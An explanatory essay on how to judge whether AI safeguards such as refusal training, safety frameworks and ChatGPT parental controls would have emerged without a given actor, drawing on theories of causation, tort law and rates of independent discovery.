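# How to judge whether an AI safeguard would have emerged without a given actor

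## What does it mean to say that an AI safeguard would not have existed without someone?

An AI safeguard is a practice or rule meant to reduce harm from an AI system. Companies, governments, researchers and campaigners all claim credit for safeguards. Anyone who does so is making a counterfactual claim, which is that without them the safeguard would be missing or worse today. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, so the claim has to rest on argument. Historians, political scientists and philosophers have worked out standards for such arguments, but no known study settles the question for any major AI safeguard.

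Much of the dispute takes place online and concerns effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put money and people into reducing the risks of AI. Sceptics say the safeguards would have happened anyway. They argue that any firm that wants to sell a reliable product has reason to measure misbehaviour in its models and study their inner workings, because customers do not want a black box. One sceptic extends this argument to governments, saying that Australian officials talk mostly about deepfake pornography and lost jobs, so their interest in an AI safety institute may owe little to people who worry about extinction.

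Defenders of the movement point to better-staffed safety institutes and outside evaluators, and to the difference between firms whose founders worried about AI risk and firms whose founders did not. One defender wrote a story about a world without the early worriers, where vendors sell raw language models under terms of service that do little more than forbid crime, and see little reason to pay for training on human preferences. The writer concedes that the story is not evidence. Others guess that such a world would look much like ours, except that AI progress would be perhaps six months to a year behind and less work would go into making AI systems do what people intend.

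"Safeguard" refers to quite different things in these arguments. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that its developer judges harmful, such as requests for help with a weapon. Red-teaming is an attempt to make a system behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses before someone exploits them. In pre-deployment testing, the developer or an outside body checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them.

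An actor here is the company, government body, campaign, research group or person credited with the safeguard. The usual way to check that credit is the but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test measures the actor's effect against a counterfactual baseline, a description of what would have happened without the actor. Nearly all the difficulty in applying the test is in establishing this baseline.

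Passing the but-for test is also not enough for credit. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, discusses the Cleopatra's nose problem, named after a remark of Pascal's. If Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, she might not have captivated Antony, and Western history might have run differently, right down to the First World War. Yet few people would call her nose a cause of that war. Similarly, refusal training would not exist without the inventors of the transistor, but nobody credits them with it. One of Fearon's remedies is to require that a cause favor the actual outcome over the many others that were possible. Cleopatra's nose made the First World War no more likely than countless other histories. In terms of probability, an actor deserves credit for a safeguard S when P(S | actor) is substantial and P(S | no actor) is clearly lower.

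### Never, later, weaker, or in another form

Fearon points out that we can explain an event, such as the existence of refusal training, only after naming the alternatives to it. The claim "without this company we would not have refusal training" could mean that models would never have learned to refuse. It could mean that they would have learned two years later, in which case the company earns acceleration credit, measured by the time it saved. It could mean that models would refuse today but give way as soon as a user rephrased the request. Or it could mean that developers would have solved the problem by other means, such as a filter that blocks harmful answers after the model has written them.

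People who seem to disagree about credit are often answering different questions. A sceptic who says that commercial pressure would have produced "something like" refusal training is conceding that the result could have taken a different form and perhaps been weaker. A defender who says that a research group "made it happen" may mean only that the group made it happen sooner. These claims also need different evidence. Showing that a safeguard would never have existed means ruling out every other route to it over an indefinite period, so that claim is very strong. Showing that it would have come later requires an estimate of timing. Showing that it would have been weaker requires some measure of quality, such as how often attacks on a model succeed or whether a framework commits the company to halt development.

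The but-for test is also known to fail in cases of overdetermination, where two actors each did enough to produce the safeguard alone. If either one were removed, the safeguard would still have existed, so neither gets credit under the test.

### Taking Anthropic out of history

Whether a safeguard would have existed without a given actor depends on how one imagines the actor's absence. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, illustrates this with his breakfast. He ate oatmeal that morning, and what he would have eaten without it depends on why there was none. If he had skipped the shopping, there would have been no bread either. If his children had finished the oatmeal, he would have eaten bread. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, makes the same point about the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand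 in 1914. The gunman might have missed altogether, missed the archduke and killed his wife, or never fired after the earlier bomb, or there might have been no plot at all. Austria-Hungary would have responded differently in each case, and the odds of war would have differed too.

The same goes for Anthropic, the AI company that a group of former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. "Without Anthropic" could describe at least these worlds:

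- The founders stay at OpenAI. OpenAI keeps some of its most safety-minded senior staff, who might have strengthened its safeguards from inside or might have lost the argument. It also faces one fewer serious rival.
- The founders leave AI altogether. OpenAI loses them just as it did in fact, and nobody gains them.
- The founders, or other people with similar worries, start a similar firm a little later. Most of what Anthropic did still happens under another name.

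A claim such as "frontier safety frameworks exist because of Anthropic" might hold in the world where the founders leave the field and fail in the world where a similar firm appears. One way to deal with this is to average over the replacements, weighting each by its likelihood:

P(S | no Anthropic) = Σ P(replacement i | no Anthropic) × P(S | replacement i)

The numbers in this example are invented. Let S be the publication of safety frameworks by several leading companies before a fixed date, and suppose its probability is 0.95 with Anthropic in the world. Without Anthropic, suppose the probability is 0.8 if the founders stay at OpenAI, 0.6 if they leave the field and 0.9 if a similar firm appears. Anthropic's contribution is then 0.15, 0.35 or 0.05, so the choice of replacement alone can change it sevenfold. Weighting the three cases by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 gives a baseline of 0.24 + 0.12 +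 0.45 = 0.81 and a contribution of 0.14.

Virmajoki would object to part of this. He argues that people confuse "what if X had been different?" with "what would have happened in the likeliest circumstances in which X was different?", and that the second question leads to a regress, since those circumstances have likeliest circumstances of their own. He advises removing the oatmeal from the kitchen and leaving everything else alone. This seems right for what came before the change, so the analyst can stipulate why Anthropic failed to appear. But the analysis has to include what people do afterwards, because that is a consequence of the change, just as the bread is, and because "it would have happened anyway" is a claim about what people would have done.

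### Standards for a sound counterfactual

Fearon holds that, where experiments are impossible, a researcher can test a causal claim only by comparing actual cases or arguing about an imagined one. A single history offers one case. With one proposed cause, the degrees of freedom (cases minus explanatory variables minus one) are 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so statistical inference is impossible until the researcher adds cases, real or imagined. But imagined cases are easy to invent, and people tend to imagine what suits them. To limit this bias, Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six criteria for imagined cases: clarity, logical consistency, a minimal rewrite of history, agreement with established theory, agreement with established statistical findings, and testable implications. Levy later revised and extended the list.

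A clear claim states exactly what changes and what is supposed to follow. A usable version of the Anthropic claim would be: "If investors had turned the founders down in 2021, after they had left OpenAI, no leading AI company would have published a frontier safety framework by the end of 2024." An advantage of this version is that it could turn out to be false. Levy warns against adding too much detail, because the probability of a long chain of events is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If a chain has five steps, each 80 per cent likely given the one before, there is only about a 33 per cent chance that all five happen.

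Under the minimal-rewrite rule, the analyst alters as little of the record as possible. A failed funding round is a small change, since new companies often fail to raise money. It also leaves less to guess about the founders, who have already resigned and would be at OpenAI only if they went back. Deleting the whole movement that worried about AI risk is a far larger change. DeepMind and OpenAI then vanish along with Anthropic, and hardly anything in the record constrains what the writer may say. According to *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (2007), statistical conclusions about counterfactuals far from the available data depend on modelling assumptions rather than evidence. Virmajoki keeps the rule as a practical guide, because far-fetched changes leave nothing to compare with. He does not accept it as universal, since a far-fetched counterfactual can still be true and explain something.

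Connecting principles are the generalisations that link the change to the result, and the analyst has to state them. They must also be compatible with the change, a condition the philosopher Nelson Goodman called cotenability. Suppose someone claims that, without Anthropic, its founders would have stayed at OpenAI and OpenAI would otherwise have behaved as it did. If they would have stayed because OpenAI's leaders had met their demands, then OpenAI would already have been behaving differently, which contradicts the second part of the claim.

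A better-known case of the same problem concerns American railways. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the nineteenth-century economy would have grown nearly as fast without them, partly because other technologies, including the motor car, would have taken their place. Jon Elster replied that a theory of invention strong enough to predict an early motor car would also predict the railway. Similarly, if someone argues that a firm similar to Anthropic was bound to appear because worried researchers and willing investors were both plentiful, the same reasoning implies that Anthropic was bound to appear too.

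Elster concluded that such counterfactuals are illegitimate. Fearon disagrees, and his argument is more convincing. Whether an event had to happen has no direct bearing on what it caused, but it does matter whether changing the event would force other changes that also affect the outcome. So the theory about worried researchers does not make the question about Anthropic meaningless. Under that theory, much of the credit goes to the conditions that would have produced another such firm, rather than to Anthropic itself. Anyone who calls Anthropic decisive needs some reason to think its founding could easily not have happened.

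The scenario also has to start from the actual facts at the time. Levy's model here is Frank Harvey's study of whether the United States would have invaded Iraq under President Al Gore. Harvey examined intelligence failures and public opinion, but also the beliefs of Gore and his probable advisers, which few people had thought relevant to explaining Bush's decision to go to war. An equivalent study for Anthropic would examine how OpenAI would have acted without Anthropic as a rival, based on what OpenAI's leaders had said about safety before 2021, which safety staff remained, and what its large customers were asking for.

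Finally, the connecting principles should have consequences that someone can check in the real world. If safety-minded researchers regularly break away to found their own companies, there should be other examples, and there are at least two. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they worried about Google's lead in AI, and one of them, Ilya Sutskever, left to start Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The OpenAI case is more useful because Anthropic did not yet exist and cannot have inspired it. Two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, but they raise the weight that a similar firm deserves in the average above.

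Levy also warns that later events can push history back onto its old course. After a Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965, which many people treat as the trigger for escalation in Vietnam, McGeorge Bundy remarked that Pleikus are like streetcars, because if you miss one, another comes along. Between 2021 and 2024, several events might have led other companies to adopt a safety framework, such as a public scandal or a demand from a government. The "never" version of the Anthropic claim must rule out all of these possibilities, and it is hard to see how it could. The "later" and "weaker" versions can meet these standards, but applying the standards doesn't show how much later or weaker the frameworks would have been.

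Hindsight also distorts the judgement. Levy notes that people who know how an event turned out tend to rate it as more likely beforehand than they would have without that knowledge, and so see the past as more fixed than it was. This biases them towards concluding that a safeguard would have emerged anyway. Self-interest has the opposite effect on people who are claiming credit for the safeguard themselves. Levy recommends comparing rival counterfactuals using the same criteria.

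### Past credit and the next effort

Credit for the past is one question, and where the next effort would matter is another. The first compares the world as it is with a world that lacked the actor. The second compares two futures, one with some additional effort and one without:

value of the next effort = P(S | effort) − P(S | no effort)

Here S is a safeguard that does not exist yet or might lapse. The formula does not include the actor's past contributions. A research group might deserve most of the credit for a technique that every company now uses, but might achieve nothing by promoting it for another year. An actor that has contributed little so far may be the one whose decision matters now.

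A commenter in *evhub's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, reasons in this forward-looking way. The commenter wants outside evaluators to get early access to new models, with permission from governments rather than the companies, and thinks that Anthropic could make this much more likely by pushing for it, after which the other large companies would not be hard to bring along. Right or wrong, this argument does not depend on whether Anthropic was decisive in 2021, but it does need its own baseline, which is what governments and the other companies will do if Anthropic keeps quiet.

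## What if several actors would each have been enough?

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates overdetermination with a forest fire. An arsonist drops a lit match in a dry forest, lightning strikes a tree there too, and either would have burned the forest down. Without the match, the lightning still burns it. Without the lightning, the match does. So by the but-for test nothing caused the fire. In symbols, with 1 for "happened" and 0 for "did not happen":

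fire = max(lightning, match)

The fire still happens if only one of the two causes is removed, but not if both are. The pair therefore passes the test, although neither cause passes it alone.

If two regulators independently threaten to ban a chatbot that has no age limit, and its maker gives in, a sceptic could correctly say of each regulator that the age limit would have come anyway, because the other's threat was enough. But by that reasoning neither regulator brought about the age limit, even though the maker added it because of their threats.

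The but-for test also fails in cases of pre-emption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes pre-emption as two routes that might each have been sufficient, of which only one operates and the other is blocked. In a standard example that Halpern repeats, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy, yet nearly everyone would say that Suzy broke it and Billy did not. This case differs from the forest fire, which the lightning and the match both caused, because Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

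"It would have happened anyway" often means that another actor was ready to produce the same safeguard. That may be true even if the first actor caused it. To tell whether one actor pre-empted the other or both produced the safeguard (overdetermination), an analyst needs evidence about how it came about. The distinction is not always sharp even in theory. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, remarks that the exact meaning of both concepts tends to remain elusive.

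### Repairing the test

In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed an early solution, which was to analyse a cause as an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. Lightning alone is insufficient to burn a forest, because a fire also needs dry wood and oxygen. But lightning is a necessary part of the combination of lightning, dry wood and oxygen, because the other two don't start a fire by themselves. The combination is sufficient for a fire but unnecessary, because a match can also start one. The match is an INUS condition in the same way.

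So far this gives the answer most people want. But Mackie also required that, for lightning to have caused this particular fire, no other sufficient package was present, and the match was part of one. Under his full account neither caused the fire, which is the same odd verdict as before. With the bottle, the result depends on how we describe Billy's package. If it is only "Billy throws accurately at a bottle", it was present, and Suzy's throw is not the cause. If it also includes "and the bottle is still standing when his rock arrives", it was absent, and Suzy's throw is the cause.

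The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", in 1985. In the wording that *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) reproduces, a cause is "a necessary element of a set of antecedent actual conditions that was sufficient" for the result. A candidate passes if some group of conditions that really held was sufficient with it but not without it. Lightning, dry wood and oxygen were sufficient for the fire, but dry wood and oxygen alone were not. The group doesn't have to include the match, so the lightning is a cause even though the match would also have been enough. The match is a cause for the same reason. Billy's throw fails the test because any sufficient group that needed it would have to include an intact bottle when his rock arrived, and there was none.

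The NESS test also covers cases in which no actor was enough alone. Suppose three campaigns press a company for a safeguard, and any two would have succeeded. Without any one of them, the other two would still have succeeded, so none passes the but-for test. But each campaign is a necessary member of a sufficient pair, so all three pass the NESS test.

The weak point of NESS is the word "sufficient". If it means only that the result follows logically, the test can mistake an effect for a cause. From "the forest burned and nobody dropped a match" one can deduce that lightning struck, but the fire did not cause the lightning. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causation, liked the idea behind NESS but wanted equations that run from causes to effects. According to *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), Wright distrusted such formal accounts, but he and Pearl agreed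 on the main point, and NESS can be written in Pearl's equations.

The philosopher David Lewis kept the counterfactual test and tried to strengthen it. In his 1973 account, one event causes another if a chain of events connects them and each event in the chain would not have happened without the one before. This helps when the back-up cause stops early. If Billy lowers his arm when he sees Suzy throw, then once her rock is in the air, the shattering depends on the rock, and the rock's flight depends on her throw. But if Billy throws too, the bottle would shatter even without Suzy's rock, so the chain breaks, as it does in the forest example.

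In 2000, Lewis revised the account to ask whether changes to one event would change whether, when and how the other happened. If Suzy had thrown earlier or with a heavier rock, the bottle would have shattered earlier or into smaller pieces, while similar changes to Billy's throw would have made no difference. An earlier lightning strike, or a match dropped on the other side of the forest, would have changed the course of the fire, so the lightning and the match both count as causes. But influence comes in degrees and almost anything nearby has a little of it, so someone has to decide how much is enough to count as a cause.

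Halpern and Pearl's definition, which Halpern simplified in 2015, requires the analyst to write down a model first. For the bottle the equations are:

- Suzy's rock hits = 1 if Suzy throws
- Billy's rock hits = 1 if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit
- bottle shatters = max(Suzy's rock hits, Billy's rock hits)

The analyst works out what actually happened, freezes some of the variables at their actual values, changes the candidate cause and recalculates. The candidate is a cause if the outcome disappears and no smaller part of the candidate would have been enough. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so the analyst may freeze that fact. Without Suzy's throw, neither rock then hits and the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw fails the test whichever variables are frozen, because Suzy's rock hits whatever he does.

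In the forest-fire example, the 2015 definition lets the analyst hold the match only at its actual value of 1 (lit), so removing the lightning alone never stops the fire. The lightning and the match are therefore jointly the cause, and each is only part of it. The 2001 and 2005 versions let the analyst suppose the match was not lit, so the lightning and the match each counted as a cause. Halpern sees the 2015 change as an advantage because it separates a fire that needed both from a fire that needed only one.

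He also shows that adding variables to the model can easily change the verdict. If the model has extra variables for "burned by lightning only", "burned by match only" and "burned by both", the lightning and the match each become full causes. If the only extra variable is "burned by match only", the lightning is a cause and the match is not even part of one. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) states explicitly that something can be a cause in one model and not in another.

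In another of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. Whether flipping the switch caused the arrival depends on the variables in the model. It did not if they represent whether each track is blocked, but it did if they record which track the train ran on. Many disputes about AI safeguards are similar, since an actor may have changed how a safeguard arrived without changing whether it arrived. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that one definition of causation is right, and settles for showing that his is useful.

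### Merging fires and mixed drugs

Courts must decide liability even when several causes would each have been enough. On 12 October 1918, fires swept through northeastern Minnesota and burned Jacob Anderson's property. He sued a railway, arguing that one of its engines had started a bog fire near his land in August, and that this fire smouldered for two months before flaring up. The railway replied, in part, that it owed nothing if other fires of unknown origin would have destroyed the property regardless. It relied on *Cook*, an 1898 Wisconsin case. According to *Kingston v. Chicago & N.W. Ry. Co.*, the railway in *Cook* escaped liability because nobody could identify the source of the second fire.

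The Minnesota Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S.P. & S.S.M.R. Co* (1920). The judges reasoned that if two railways set fires that merged, both would be liable even though either fire would have done the damage. They held that a railway was still liable if the other fire's origin was unknown. The trial judge had told the jury to ask whether the bog fire was "a material or substantial factor". *Anderson* is a weaker example of overdetermination than it looks, because the judges doubted that the evidence raised the issue.

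The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on civil wrongs, drops the "substantial factor" wording. It keeps but-for cause as the general rule, but under an exception in section 27, if several acts would each alone have caused the harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause. Both fires would qualify, but Billy's throw would not, because his rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

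The U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) required but-for cause, though in a different kind of case. Joshua Banka died after taking heroin and several other drugs, and the man who sold him the heroin received the 20-year minimum sentence that applies when death "results from" the drug. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed, but neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it. The Court reversed the sentence enhancement. Justice Scalia wrote that when a baseball team wins 1–0 on a home run, the victory results from that home run, but nobody would say that a 5–2 win resulted from the first batter's home run.

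No expert thought the heroin alone would have killed Banka, so Scalia left open the case where one attacker stabs a man, another shoots him, and either wound would have killed him. *Burrage* therefore does not contradict *Anderson*. A note in the Harvard Law Review points out that without some exception, the penalty may apply to nobody when several drugs were each enough to kill. Like the heroin, many campaigns for AI safeguards plausibly contributed to the outcome, but nobody has shown that they were either necessary or enough. Such a campaign does not count as a cause under *Burrage*, but it might under NESS if it completed a set of conditions sufficient to produce the safeguard.

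### Chatbots and minors in 2025

In 2025, companies and governments introduced several protections for minors who use chatbots, and many actors had a claim to them. The main dates are these:

- **26 August.** Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam. The court's filing stamp is on the complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025). The same day, in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company promised parental controls "soon".
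- **2 September.** OpenAI promised the controls within a month, in OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025).
- **11 September.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and the developer of Character.AI, to report on how their companion chatbots affect children.
- **29 September.** OpenAI launched the controls, with OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025).
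- **13 October.** California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in force from 1 January 2026.
- **29 October.** Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November.

Dates alone rule out some claims. SB 243 was signed two weeks after OpenAI's parental controls launched, so the signing cannot have caused them. The FTC issued its orders nine days after OpenAI set its deadline for the controls, so the orders did not cause that promise, though they may have made it harder to break. OpenAI could have been anticipating SB 243, since legislators had been debating it for most of 2025, but that claim needs evidence that OpenAI was reacting to the bill. SB 243 would also have been a poor backup, because it requires operators to have a procedure for suicidal users and to remind minors to take breaks,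 but not to offer parental controls.

The lawsuit is harder to judge. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) reports that the rollout followed pressure from families, and Reuters' *OpenAI launches parental controls in ChatGPT* (2025) adds growing scrutiny by American regulators. OpenAI credited the charity Common Sense Media and the attorneys general of California and Delaware with informing its approach, and did not mention the suit. None of these accounts addresses what OpenAI would have done if the Raines had not sued.

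That depends mostly on what OpenAI had already planned. On 2 September the company wrote that "earlier this year" it had begun building more ways for families to use ChatGPT together. It was a defendant when it wrote this, a week after the suit, and it gave no launch date. Still, some earlier work is likely, because OpenAI promised the controls on the day of the filing and launched them 34 days later, with linked accounts and human review of alerts about distressed teenagers. Either the work was already under way or the company had known for a while that the case was coming.

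The table shows each test's result for the suit and for the plan, where the outcome is "OpenAI offered parental controls by 29 September 2025". The four situations are hypothetical. OpenAI could have built the controls from nothing in 34 days in every situation except the second.

| OpenAI's position when the Raines sued | But-for | Mackie | NESS | Lewis (2000) | Halpern–Pearl (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
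| No plan for controls | Suit | Suit | Suit | Suit | Suit |
| Controls planned for a later date, which the suit brought forward | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| September launch already settled, so the suit changed nothing | Neither | Plan, if the suit's package counts as incomplete | Plan | Plan | Plan |
| Launch undecided, with the plan and the suit each enough | Neither | Neither | Both | Both, if each affected the date or content | Both jointly, each only part of the cause |

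The tests give different answers only in the last two rows, so a dated product plan from before the suit would matter more than the choice between theories. The second row fits the public record slightly better than the others. On 26 August OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more about its safeguards after its next major update, but was doing so now because of recent cases. Outside events therefore brought forward the announcement, and perhaps the product too.

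An earlier plan would not prove that OpenAI acted unprompted, either. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death. If that case led OpenAI to start work in 2025, Lewis's causal chain runs from Garcia's suit through the plan to the controls, and she deserves some of the credit.

The organisations that OpenAI thanked are more likely to have shaped the parental controls than to have caused them. OpenAI had promised the controls before it held its wider talks with advocacy groups and policymakers in September. After two weeks of those talks, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) added hours during which a parent can block a teenager's access. Nothing suggests that these advisers were needed if the outcome is parental controls in general, but one of them may have been if the outcome includes blocked hours. OpenAI did not say whose idea those were.

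Character.AI's decision to keep minors out of open-ended chats is a better candidate for overdetermination. By the end of October the company faced lawsuits from families, an FTC order and a new state law, SB 243, though the law does not require companies to take this step. In its announcement the company cited news reports and questions from regulators. Suppose the lawsuits and the FTC order were each enough. Then neither passes the but-for test, both pass NESS, and under Halpern's 2015 definition they are jointly the cause. But no public evidence shows that either was enough.

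The pressures may not have been independent. If the FTC acted because families had sued, there would have been no order without the lawsuits, so the families pass the but-for test. The Raine suit, against a different company, could have affected Character.AI by prompting the FTC to act or through publicity. The analyst therefore has to ask what each pressure depended on before treating one as a backup for another.

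### Causes that made no difference

These repairs sort actors into causes and non-causes, and critics can object that they do not measure how much difference a cause made. Halpern discusses a 17–2 vote in which each of the 17 winning voters is a cause under the older Halpern–Pearl definitions. Each of the ten winners in a 10–9 vote is also a cause, although there a single voter could have changed the result. Scalia raised a similar point in *Burrage* when he asked whether, if a contribution is enough, the drug must make death 50 per cent more likely, or 15, or 5. This objection is serious for a charity deciding whether to fund another lawsuit. In the last row of the table, the suit is a cause under NESS, but the controls would have arrived by the same date without it.

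The objection is right about that decision, but measuring each actor's difference separately can also mislead the charity. When two regulators each threatened to ban the chatbot, neither made a difference given the other's threat. If the charity had supported both and cut off both for that reason, it would lose the age limit. Using NESS or Halpern's joint cause, it would have considered removing the two together, then asked how much later or weaker the age limit would have been without them. Splitting that combined difference into numerical shares requires a further rule.

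## How much earlier did an actor make a safeguard arrive?

Even if every major chatbot would eventually have learned to refuse requests for bomb recipes, whoever worked on the problem, the people who solved it first may still have mattered. Without them, the public would have gone some years without the protection.

Acceleration credit counts those years:

acceleration credit = T₀ − T₁

An actor's credit is T₀ − T₁, where T₁ is the date the safeguard arrived and T₀ is the date it would have arrived without the actor. If a company introduced refusals in January 2023 and its rivals would have done so in January 2025, the company gets credit for two years. If nobody else would ever have done it, the credit has no limit, so that claim needs a cut-off date.

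Two dates are a crude measure, because safeguards spread from firm to firm and some versions work better than others. A finer one uses coverage, C(t), the share of users a safeguard protects at time t, scaled down if the protection is weak. A filter that stops half of all harmful answers for 80 per cent of users has a coverage of 0.4. The credit is then the area between the curve with the actor (C₁) and the curve without it (C₀):

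credit = ∫ [C₁(t) − C₀(t)] dt

The area is measured in years of full coverage. If the company above serves half of all users, and its rivals would have adopted refusals in January 2025 either way, the area is 0.5 × 2 = 1 year. The formula also covers cases where the actor changed only the quality of a safeguard. If everyone would have received a filter on the same day without the actor, but it would have stopped 70 per cent of harmful answers instead of 90, comparing dates would give the actor no credit. The area, however, grows by 0.2 for every year the actor's filter remains better than the alternative.

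### Waiting for someone else

Nobody can observe T₀, but a simple model gives a feel for its size. Suppose everyone other than the actor, taken together, would produce the safeguard at a constant rate of a per year. The chance that it is still missing after t years is e^(−at), and the average wait is the area under that curve, 1/a. If the actor works on it independently at rate b, the rates add up and the average wait falls to 1/(a + b). The expected gain from having the actor is the difference:

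G = 1/a − 1/(a + b)

With a = b = 0.5, others alone would take two years on average, and with the actor's help they would take one. So the actor is expected to make the safeguard arrive one year earlier.

If we know that the actor came first, the expected time saved is two years rather than one. Because the others succeed at a constant rate, they are no closer to success than when they started, and on average they would have needed another two years. The one-year figure is the average before anyone has succeeded, when the actor has a b/(a + b) = 50 per cent chance of coming first and saving two years, and a 50 per cent chance of coming second and saving nothing. A funder deciding whether to support the actor should use one year, and a historian who knows that the actor came first should use two.

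Both figures shrink as others become more likely to do the work. In this table b stays at 0.5:

| Others' rate a (per year) | Chance the actor comes first | Further wait if it did | Expected gain beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | 10 years | 8.3 years |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 years | 1 year |
| 1 | 33% | 1 year | 4 months |
| 2 | 20% | 6 months | 5 weeks |

As the field gets busier, the expected gain falls faster than the wait because the actor is less likely to finish first, and finishing first saves less time.

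Anyone evaluating a charity that lobbies for new laws has to do the same calculation. Evaluators usually multiply the law's benefit per year by the number of years the campaign brought it forward, then apply a discount for the chance that the campaign made no difference. In an invented example, a law that prevents 100 deaths a year, a speed-up of two years and a 50 per cent discount give 100 deaths prevented. The number of years is by far the most uncertain of these figures. If one in ten of the countries without such a law passes one each year, the average wait is about ten years, but a country where a minister has already promised a bill would probably pass one sooner. Evaluators can also count the same doubt twice. A 50 per cent chance of a two-year speed-up is an expected speed-up of one year, so applying the discount to that one year would wrongly halve the charity's credit.

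### How often someone else gets there

All of this depends on a, and the history of invention is the obvious place to look for it. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for the telephone on the same day. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 such cases. Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, concludes from such surveys that two or more independent teams invented almost every significant technology at about the same time. He adds that between 90 and 98 per cent of modern patent lawsuits target independent inventors rather than copiers. John Howells and Ron Katznelson, in IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley’s “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (2011), argue that he gets the facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers and James Watt, among others. Lemley rejects their critique in *Lemley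 Responds* (2011).

Even if Lemley is right about every case, a list of independent discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the ideas that only one person had. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that try to count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent reported that someone had already beaten them to their current project, which suggests a rate of about 2.5 per cent over a project's whole life. In the database where structural biologists deposit nearly all their protein models, two teams had worked independently on 2.9 per cent of the proteins. Formal disputes over who invented something first suggest a rate of only 0.02 per cent among American patents.

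If there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year that someone else publishes an abandoned idea, the chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent (0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰). Most people who say "it would have happened anyway" have a much shorter delay in mind. But the average idea is not very important, and important ones attract more competitors. For example, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy therefore tries 10 per cent a year for an important idea, which lowers the chance of a twenty-year gap to 12 per cent. On his account, the ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are working on them.

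Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, explains why a single rate won't work. Historians know which scientists made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. If enough of the scientists working on a problem were removed, the discovery might stop being inevitable, at least for a while. In the model, a is roughly the number of teams at work multiplied by the rate at which each succeeds. Merton also thought that a scientific genius does the work of many other scientists, so a genius can make a discovery come much earlier even if it was inevitable.

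The value of a also depends on what counts as the same idea, which social scientists have debated, sometimes fiercely, according to INSEAD Knowledge. "Some method of making chatbots behave" has many possible inventors and a high rate, while one particular method has fewer and a lower rate.

### The argument over human feedback

The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Developers use it to teach models to refuse requests, among many other things. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his own work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He recalls that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. His team got it working, first outside language and then, by 2019,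 in language models.

He thinks that even without him, people were increasingly certain to do RLHF as it became more valuable, and that imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well in the meantime. He guesses "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He was partly defending himself against critics who blamed him for speeding up AI.

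One of those critics replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and ChatGPT. The critic also argued that RLHF was not inevitable, because in the year and a half between the two releases, no other company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. The gap was actually about two and a half years, from mid-2020 to November 2022, which strengthens the critic's argument. DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human ratings, in September 2022. But Sparrow doesn't show that a team independent of Christiano's circle would have developed RLHF, which is the evidence the critic wanted, because one of its authors was Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's language-model work on human feedback before moving to DeepMind.

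In the waiting-time model, if independent teams produce RLHF at an average rate of a times per year, the chance of seeing none in 2.5 years is e^(−2.5a). That is 29 per cent for a = 0.5, 8 per cent for a = 1 and under 1 per cent for a = 2. The lack of independent versions is therefore strong evidence against rivals being only months away, but weak evidence against an average wait of two years. OpenAI had been publishing its method since 2017, so rivals could have copied it. Their failure to do so suggests that they did not yet want it very much.

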